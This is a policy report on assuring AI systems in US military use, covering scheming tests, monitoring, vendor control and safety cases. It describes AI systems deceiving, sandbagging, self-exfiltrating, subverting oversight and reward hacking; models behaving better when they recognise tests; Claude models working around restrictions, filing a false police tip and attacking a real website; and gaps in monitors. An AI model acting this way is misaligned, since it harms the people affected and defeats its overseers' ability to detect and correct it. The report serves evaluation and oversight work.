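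Anthropic has also applied internal methods to a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It identified patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test and suppressed them while the model worked. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases, as one would expect if awareness of being tested had been improving the results. Anthropic still judged the model better aligned than its predecessors. A tester with only black-box access could not have run this experiment. It gives only a rough estimate of how far the ordinary tests were misleading, because suppressing a pattern may disturb other parts of the model's processing.

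How much further these methods can go is disputed. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, argues that interpretability could make high-stakes deployment safer and that agencies should favour interpretable models when buying AI. It also concedes that interpretability research lags behind model capabilities, that companies expected to need five to ten years to understand models reliably, and that nobody yet has a good way to rank models by interpretability. Without such a ranking, agencies would find it hard to apply that preference.

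The memo mentions several sceptics, including Hendrycks and Hiscott, who argued in 2025 that a large model may be too complex to explain briefly enough for a person to understand. They may be right about complete explanations, but an auditor can do useful work without one. The more serious problem for assurance is that an auditor who finds no suspicious features cannot tell how many the tools missed.

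### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published a series of reports on the risk that misalignment in its own models will lead to catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at very low but not fully negligible. In August 2026 the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to the hacking incidents.

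In the August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without being caught. It considers undetected, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely. It argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop other kinds of misalignment before they led to catastrophe, but says these safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work against the hidden, pervasive kind.

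Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

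A conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is low because a model's capabilities are limited will no longer hold as models improve. It may also apply poorly to a military network, because an agent needs considerable skill to cause a catastrophe from inside a software company but may need much less if a commander has already connected it to the systems that move forces. A model with a low risk of causing a catastrophe could still produce many misleading summaries.

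Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency that relied on the published report would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

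Readers had less evidence to examine in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a reasonable concern. Cotra argues that outside scientists still need that evidence, because the field has no settled methods and they should be able to judge an evaluator's reasoning for themselves. Cleared government testers could perhaps see the evidence withheld from competitors if their agency negotiated for access.

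In its earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This gives an agency a reason to wait a month before deploying a new model, and to collect reports of what went wrong during that month. But public use is a poor guide to how a model will behave on tasks the public never sets, such as planning strikes.

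### A proposal to test for covert aims

In October 2025, Pistillo and Stix proposed that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies test models for scheming, which means pursuing misaligned aims while hiding them. Both work for Apollo Research, which conducts such tests and would benefit if governments required them. Their proposal lists eight behaviours that the tests should look for at a minimum. The examples below are invented and involve an agent with access to an agency's files.

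| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Subverting oversight | The agent tries to switch off the log of its actions |
| Self-exfiltration | It tries to copy what it believes are its own weights to another machine |
| Sandbagging | It deliberately fails a test of its hacking ability |
| Sabotage | It puts a flaw into a supply plan on purpose |
| Covert whistleblowing | It sends a file to a journalist without telling the user |
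| Reward hacking | It fills summaries with phrases that the automated grader favours |
| Covert privilege escalation | It secretly obtains access to a restricted tool |
| Intentional lying | It reports having checked a source that it knows it never opened |

Testers would first run developmental tests in a closed environment. Only models that passed would go on to operational testing, starting with unclassified, low-stakes work such as preparing documents. If a monitor flagged something suspicious, the testers would record the situation and rerun it thousands of times in the closed environment to see what the model might have done next. They would also test the safeguards around the model, in case a scheming model passed the other tests.

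Before any of this, the agency would write down the failure rates it could accept and the access, time and number of tests evaluators would need. Pistillo and Stix would put these requirements in the test and evaluation master plan. For prototype contracts, they would also make them a condition of success, so a company whose model schemed too often would not get the production contract. They were particularly concerned about models customised for classified work, which outside researchers will probably never be able to examine.

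Running the tests looks manageable. To support a claim that each of the eight behaviours occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 staged situations, the rule of three requires 3,000 runs per behaviour with no occurrences, or 24,000 runs in all. If an automated grader flags 1% of the runs and a person needs half an hour to review each flagged run, the review takes 120 hours, or three weeks' work for one person. Writing thousands of different realistic situations would take far more work, although the agency could reuse them for later models as long as they stayed secret.

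False alarms are a bigger difficulty. Many experiments on scheming give the model a goal and urge it to pursue that goal, so a model that then deceives people may be following instructions. Pistillo and Stix accept this and would treat such results more leniently than scheming that arises without prompting. They suggest that the acceptable rate could be zero for some uses, including warfighting. But if reviewers wrongly confirmed scheming in one run in 10,000, a model that never schemed would have a 91% chance of failing at least once in 24,000 runs. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that the science cannot yet support a precise threshold, and that preset rates can only identify models that are clearly intolerable.

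Officials in a hurry could also object that scheming is the wrong thing to worry about. Pistillo and Stix accept that it may pose no imminent danger in current models, and a summariser without tools cannot copy its weights anywhere. An agency with few testers would probably prevent more harm by counting that summariser's ordinary omissions. The objection is much weaker for agents that can change files or send messages. Some of the eight behaviours also matter whatever causes them. If a model reports a source check that never took place, an analyst who relies on it is misled whether or not the model intended to deceive.

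The list also leaves out harm that a model makes no attempt to hide. Anthropic's hacking incidents came from models that persisted with a narrow task, which a model can do openly. Such a model could pass tests designed to catch concealment, so testers would need to stage situations in which the assigned task leads the model to do something it should not.

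## Controllability: monitoring, correcting and withdrawing a system in use

Some faults get past every test, so an agency also needs controllability, the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. Somebody has to notice the fault, somebody with authority has to decide what to do, and the intervention has to take effect before the fault causes harm. The unit also needs a fallback for doing the work once the system is off.

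Noticing, deciding and acting all take time, and for the agency to be in control,

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done.

Suppose an agent that plans supplies assigns fuel to the wrong depot at 06:00, and the trucks leave at noon. An officer checks the plan at 09:00, takes an hour to work out what went wrong, and needs ten minutes to stop the agent and correct the orders. The orders are corrected by 10:10, before the trucks leave. If the officer checks plans only in the evening, the officer can still stop the agent, but the trucks have already left with the fuel. If the trucks leave at 06:05, even an instant alert comes too late, because the officer needs an hour to understand the error. The agency then has to slow the agent down, for example by holding its orders until a person releases them.

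### What monitoring takes

Monitoring starts with logs, which should record every input to an agent (including documents it fetched), every output and every tool call, along with the version of the model and its instructions. If the logs leave out tool calls, an investigator can see that the agent reported sending a file but not where the file went.

The agency also needs a baseline record of how often faults occur when the system is working as it did in testing. Suppose 2% of summaries omitted a name in testing, and an expert now spends about 33 hours a week rechecking 200 random summaries. If the error rate hasn't changed, the expert should find about four that omit a name. The agency then sets a threshold for how many faulty summaries trigger an investigation.

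| True share of bad summaries | Chance of an alarm each week, if it takes 10 | Chance of an alarm each week, if it takes 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (unchanged) | 0.7% | 5% |
| 4% | 28% | 55% |
| 10% | over 99% | over 99% |

Either threshold will catch a sudden, severe fault in the first week. If the fault rate only doubles, the threshold of ten takes three or four weeks on average to raise an alarm, and by then an agency on a 30-day schedule may be about to replace the model. The threshold of eight takes about two weeks but produces a false alarm about every 20 weeks.

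A new dialect in the traffic can also make the summariser worse, so the agency should track the summariser's inputs too. By monitoring the share of messages in each language, the agency may notice such a change before the expert finds the bad summaries.

The version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security customers records a risk score for each prompt. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot access the scores, and the safeguard that produces them cannot block anything. The scores are therefore useful only if a government employee looks at them, and GAO's survey suggests that some Pentagon offices have not decided who will do this.

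Reviewing a monitor's alerts can take a lot of staff time. If an agency's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have 1,000 false alerts to review. At five minutes each, that is about 83 hours of work every day. An office with two reviewers will soon start dismissing alerts unread.

### How slowly a capable developer noticed

On 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, and the tip ended up as spam. But the police called the two-month delay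 in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Because the two months include the time taken to tell the police, detection alone may have been quicker.

Anthropic was better placed to notice than most agencies would be, because it built the model and could read the transcripts. It had the same advantage in the hacking exercises in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. The evidence was therefore in the company's own files, but Anthropic found it only when it searched them. Searching old transcripts can show how much went wrong, but only after it has happened.

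Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks an agent's actions as they happen. If a model aggressively tries to probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Noticing, deciding and acting together then take less time than a single step. The classifier works only for behaviour it was built to recognise, and an agent filling in a form on a website it is allowed to visit may look as if it is doing its job even when it isn't. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a cruder control that doesn't depend on detecting a problem, but it makes the tests less realistic.

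### The operator as a safeguard

The Pentagon and its suppliers often point to the human who makes the final decision as a safeguard, but this works only if that person would catch the machine's mistakes. People tend to defer to a machine's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It leads them to miss problems the machine failed to flag and to follow recommendations they had the information to reject.

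For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed the advice about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it. Professionals make similar errors. In a 1998 simulator study of 25 airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning that no other instrument supported. Many of them later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

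In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from an AI system or a human analyst and let them change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge deferred to it most, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. The participants were members of the public, and experiments on serving officers are much rarer, so this is indirect evidence about the military. Still, a short introductory course might move some staff from wariness of AI to overconfidence in it.

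The best-known military cases involve the Patriot, a US Army missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew shot it down. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, the battery had no link to the wider air picture, and the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

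On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without intending to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The crew lost control mainly because they did not clearly understand what the system would do next, rather than because they deferred to bad advice.

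A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had largely run automatically, with crews "trained to trust the system's software". Automatic operation makes sense against a mass missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to result in someone's death.

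People can make mistakes even when the machine is right, so trusting it less is only a partial answer. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but under stress some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

Advocates of human oversight reply that training and design can improve people's judgement, and small experiments support this. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated task of telling friendly soldiers from hostile ones with an imperfect identification aid. People adjusted their reliance on the aid more sensibly when they were told how reliable it was. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested 18 people on a simulated targeting task. When a generally reliable aid made a mistake, people did worse if it had recommended a decision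 than if it had only organised the information. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although this did not eliminate over-reliance.

An agency could apply these results cheaply by telling users the error rate in each condition, showing them the evidence before the recommendation, and planting known errors in their training. The planted errors would also measure how well operators catch mistakes. If reviewers approve 30 of 50 planted wrong targets, for example, they miss 60% of errors. If 1% of the software's targets are wrong in use, and reviewers miss the same share, 0.6% of all its targets would be wrong but approved. At the rate US forces struck targets in Iran, 340 a day, that would be about two wrong targets a day.

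Training doesn't help an operator who has no time to check. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and Stanley told Congress that Maven had cut some targeting timelines to seconds.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American officials have also worried that a vendor might have too much control over a deployed system. Their argument with Anthropic began over the terms of use. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a policy that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

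Anthropic based its case partly on controllability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows a degree of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

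The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a supplier to respond. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, similarly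 pointed to the operational uncertainty created when a mission-critical vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred companies that work with the military from doing business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Michael was still negotiating, and on 4 March he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

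The courts have so far divided over the two designations. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set one aside as baseless and as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, or access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

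On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the kill-switch question by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority assumed that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law concerns what a company does, whatever its reasons. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop sabotage and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes.

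The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

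Both courts' accounts of the technology can be right. A vendor cannot reach into a classified network and switch off its model, but it decides how the next version will behave. If the Pentagon does replace its models within 30 days of each release, the vendor's control over new versions matters more than its inability to switch off the current one. Vendors that accepted the Pentagon's terms have the same control, though, and can introduce a harmful change by accident. Excluding one company does not protect the Pentagon from that, but testing each release and keeping the previous one available gives it some protection.

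### The rule against vendor kill switches

In June, during the lawsuits, Trump made a version of the Pentagon's position official policy. His memorandum, NSPM-11, bars companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) adds that agencies are to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. In his part of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says he thinks the rule settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. He would like Congress to decide.

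The rule probably prohibits vendor-operated safeguards that can block a request, as those on the commercial version of Claude sometimes can, unless the government approves them. An agency could run the same kind of safeguard itself, in which case it would choose what to block and would need people who know how to adjust the settings. The rule does not stop a vendor from monitoring its model, although secrecy already prevents this on classified networks.

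Repairs are slower on a classified network. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency and outside partners to fix it. On a classified network, someone in government has to notice the fault, write a description that the vendor is allowed to read, wait for a fix, test it and approve it. That sequence is sensible for a routine improvement, but an enemy who has found a phrase that makes the summariser leave out names can keep using it until the fix is approved.

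Agencies could shorten the wait for repairs by approving some in advance. A contract might let the vendor supply a stricter input filter for installation within 24 hours, provided that government staff can remove it, but still require full testing of any change to the model's weights. Approval protects the government only if its testers can tell what has changed, and an official who approves a new model without testing it does not really know how it was modified.

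### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

The dispute also showed how hard it can be to withdraw a model. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order. The Pentagon, which had called Claude a significant risk, gave its offices up to 180 days to remove it. Its targeting platform was still running Claude when the campaign against Iran began the day after Trump's order. Six months is reasonable for an orderly replacement of a supplier, and the Pentagon could perhaps have moved faster in an emergency. But if the model had developed a dangerous fault that week, commanders might have had to choose between using it anyway and losing part of their targeting system during a war.

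A fallback has to be ready before anyone needs it. For some aircraft, engineers can pair a runtime monitor with a verified backup controller. An agency that uses an AI system to summarise messages could keep the last version that passed its tests installed on the same machines and practise switching to it. If both versions share the fault, analysts have to read the messages themselves. If they can read only 300 of the 3,000 that arrive each day, the agency should decide in advance how to choose those 300. Analysts should also do some of this work regularly so that they don't forget how.

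### Rules for autonomous weapons and a record of incidents

The Pentagon's main policy on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that recommends targets to a person, as Maven does, generally falls outside that definition, even if the person approves every recommendation.

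NSPM-11 required an update to the directive by 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act on 10 June. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that human operators be able to supervise the systems it covers, intervene or terminate their operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The systems would have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.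 DOT&E would judge whether the systems work against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

These were committee proposals, and they become law only if they are kept in the final act, which Congress usually passes in December. They cover most of what controllability needs but, as the Arms Control Association describes them, set no time limits. A weapon could have a working stop control that takes longer to act than the missile takes to reach its target. The requirement to record a system's "logic" is also hard to meet for a language model, because the reasons it gives may be false. A record of the exact inputs, outputs and software version would be more useful to an investigator, who could use it to rerun the decision.

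The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than failures that cause harm. If one wrong target in 20 gets past the last human check, a unit that records every wrong target has 20 cases to learn from, instead of the one it would have if it recorded only wrongful strikes. People report their own near misses only if they expect no punishment. American pilots send their reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly.

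A military repository would need similar protection. People outside the unit that made a report would also need to read it, or it could end up as isolated as the analyst's reported 2019 note about the Minab school. Vendors should receive unclassified summaries of the failures they are expected to repair.

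## Assurance: turning evidence into a decision, and who judges it

Before a commander relies on an AI system, someone has to decide whether the test scores, red-team findings and incident reports are good enough for the intended use. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has the properties claimed for it, based on evidence that others can inspect.

Testing produces some of that evidence. Certification records an authorised person's judgement of the evidence, as when an official signs an authorization to operate (ATO). Trust is a user's willingness to rely on the system, and it may be unfounded. An analyst who has read a summariser's output for six months without noticing a problem probably trusts it, but could not have told from the summaries alone that it had left out names.

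The Pentagon's language tends to merge these ideas. CDAO officials told GAO that their Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. That works when the tests go well, but bad results ought to lower trust, and a team whose job is to speed up adoption has a reason to play them down.

### What an assurance case contains

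An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Suppose an agency claims that its summariser omits a named person from fewer than one message in 100. Its evidence is a test on 300 messages that produced no omissions. The argument is that testers drew those messages at random from last month's traffic, so the result should hold for similar traffic. The stated assumption is that next month's traffic will be similar.

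A good case also lists the doubts that would defeat the claim, which engineers call defeaters. Someone may find messages in which the summariser drops names, which directly contradicts the claim. The evidence may be unsound, for instance because the checkers only skimmed the originals. Or the evidence may be sound but fail to support the claim, because all 300 messages were in English and half the real traffic is in Arabic. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that confidence in a claim should grow as engineers list and eliminate such doubts. The method depends on people thinking of the right doubts, but critics can add to the list.

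If an investigator later discredits one test, a reader of a case written this way can trace which claims relied on it. A folder of test reports does not show which claims depend on which tests.

### A worked case: drafting target nominations

Consider an invented tool that combines imagery, intelligence reports and database entries and drafts target nominations, which human reviewers approve or reject. Suppose the unit's present method wrongly approves a civilian site once in every 200 nominations. The office that wants to field the tool makes this claim:

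When the unit uses version 4.1 to nominate fixed sites in one named region, and reviewers spend at least 20 minutes on each draft, no more than one draft in 200 leads to the approval of a civilian site.

The argument for the number is short. If at most one draft in 20 names a civilian site, and reviewers reject at least nine in ten of those, the share of drafts that are wrong and approved is at most

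0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or one in 200.

The whole claim rests on five smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence that would support it | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At most one draft in 20 names a civilian site | A test on archived cases where the truth came out later | The archive covers only sites that somebody went back to check |
| Reviewers reject at least nine in ten wrong drafts | A trial with planted errors | Reviewers have less time in war than they had in the trial |
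| The records behind the drafts are current | A check of randomly chosen entries against new imagery and public sources | Sites have changed since the check |
| The unit is running the tested version and nobody has tampered with it | Signatures, access permissions and a red-team report | Poisoned training data has left a hidden trigger |
| Staff would notice a decline and stop using the tool in time | Logs, weekly rechecks and a timed drill | Nobody reads the logs at night |

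The claim that reviewers catch more than nine in ten errors is the weakest. Suppose testers plant 40 wrong drafts and the reviewers reject 38, or 95%. Reviewers who miss 15% of errors would still do this well about one time in 20. With two misses, the testers would have needed about 61 planted errors to support the claim. They can make up the shortfall in a day or two.

The assumption about time is harder to fix. If the unit nominated 340 sites a day, the rate at which US forces struck targets in Iran, reviewing each draft for 20 minutes would take 113 hours, or 15 people working eight-hour shifts. Five reviewers could spend about seven minutes on each draft, and the trial provides no evidence about how many errors people catch in that time.

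Multiplying the two rates also assumes that reviewers are as good at catching the tool's real errors as they were at catching the planted ones. Suppose one in five of its errors comes from an outdated record, and the reviewers catch none of these because they are looking at the same record. They still catch nine in ten of the rest. The share of drafts that are wrong and approved is then

0.05 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.014,

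or about one in 71, nearly three times what the office claimed. Both trials could have been honest and competent. The error lies in the argument that joins them, and a reviewer who read only the two test reports would probably miss it. The reported failure at Minab, where staff relied on an outdated record, was of this kind.

An official who signs this case accepts that, at 100 drafts a day, the unit may approve a civilian site every two days. The error rate is the same as the present method's, but if the tool triples nominations, it also triples mistakes. The official also assumes that the unit will keep enough reviewers, and accepts that nobody has ruled out a hidden trigger. The approval should lapse if the version, the region or the reviewing time changes. An ATO would cover most of the fourth row of the table and none of the other rows.

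When the vendor releases version 4.2, the office needs new evidence that the tool is accurate and has not been tampered with. It probably also needs to repeat the reviewer trial, since the new version may make different mistakes. Its database checks and drills mostly carry over, so an office with 30 days to field the new version could save a good deal of work if it wrote the first case properly.

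### British practice and the Nimrod Review

Safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, have a longer history in Britain than in the United States. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations submit a safety case to the regulator. The Ministry of Defence also asks for safety cases for military equipment. Its safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, calls for an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment. American agencies have relied more on prescribed tests and procedures, although the National Research Council's 2007 report on dependable software recommended something similar to a safety case.

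The ministry's main rules for AI, in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), cover everything from office tools to weapons. Each major part of the ministry has to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams have to assess the ethical risks of their projects, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The rules add to existing safety regulations, so a team that puts AI into a vehicle still has to argue that the vehicle is safe. Like the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, they leave each project to decide what failure rate is acceptable. But they require the team that wants to field a system to make the case for it, whereas under Hegseth's strategy, which lists testing among the possible "blockers", an official who asks for more evidence may have to justify the delay.

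A safety case can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the *Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct, and that a careful safety case would have identified the danger.

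Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left open about 40% of the hazards it had listed and left another 30% unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, it did not tell the ministry this when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, a company the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

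An office could easily make the same mistake with a chatbot that more than a million staff already use. Months without a known disaster give some evidence about common faults, but very little about rare faults or how the chatbot would perform in a new use.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the problem is partly in the method. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so she would have them look for ways it could be unsafe. Defenders of safety cases answer that a case with a serious list of defeaters already does this. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "risk cases", make them much shorter, and have people who knew the aircraft write them. There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, so people argue mostly from experience and individual disasters.

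One remedy that would suit AI systems is for the office to record evidence against its claim as carefully as evidence for it, including every failed test, who decided that the failure did not matter, and when. Keeping this record would take almost no effort, and it would help outsiders judge decisions like that of the ACAS Xu engineers, who accepted that 35 networks had broken a requirement.

The other remedy is independent challenge, in which a second team tries to refute the case and the official reads both sides before signing. This takes skilled people, whom most offices lack. QinetiQ's role shows that working for a different company is not enough. A challenger has to read and understand the evidence, have time to dispute it, and be able to object without losing the next contract.

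### The Pentagon's independent test office

The Pentagon's closest equivalent to such a challenger is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
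|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press accounts of the same audit give a higher starting number. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 posts before the cut, 106 of them filled. Part of the difference may be that GAO's table has no row for the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, which the reorganisation abolished.

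By January 2026, the office's oversight list had shrunk from 265 programmes to 173, but the number of programmes per authorised post had risen from about three before the cuts to about 3.8. Some of the staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, or ones in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. They named electronic warfare as one gap, according to Military Times.

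Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery. He projected savings of $300 million a year. In a November 2025 speech, he stated the general idea: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That means accepting more bad purchases so that troops less often have to fight without something they need.

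Some evidence supports his position. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, and it identified no fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed because of the changes. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who directed the office in the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do the job, "especially the annual report". DOT&E did produce its next annual report, although by then it had 45 posts.

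But the absence of a known case is weak evidence, because finding such faults was the job of the people who left. The Pentagon has also given outsiders little information to check its reasoning. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained to Hegseth that he had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). As of May, DOT&E had also failed to send Congress a report on how the changes affected its work. The report was due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act.

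### Fast-track programmes and missing reports

New technology often reaches the armed forces through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110, according to Military Times. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires of major programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes.

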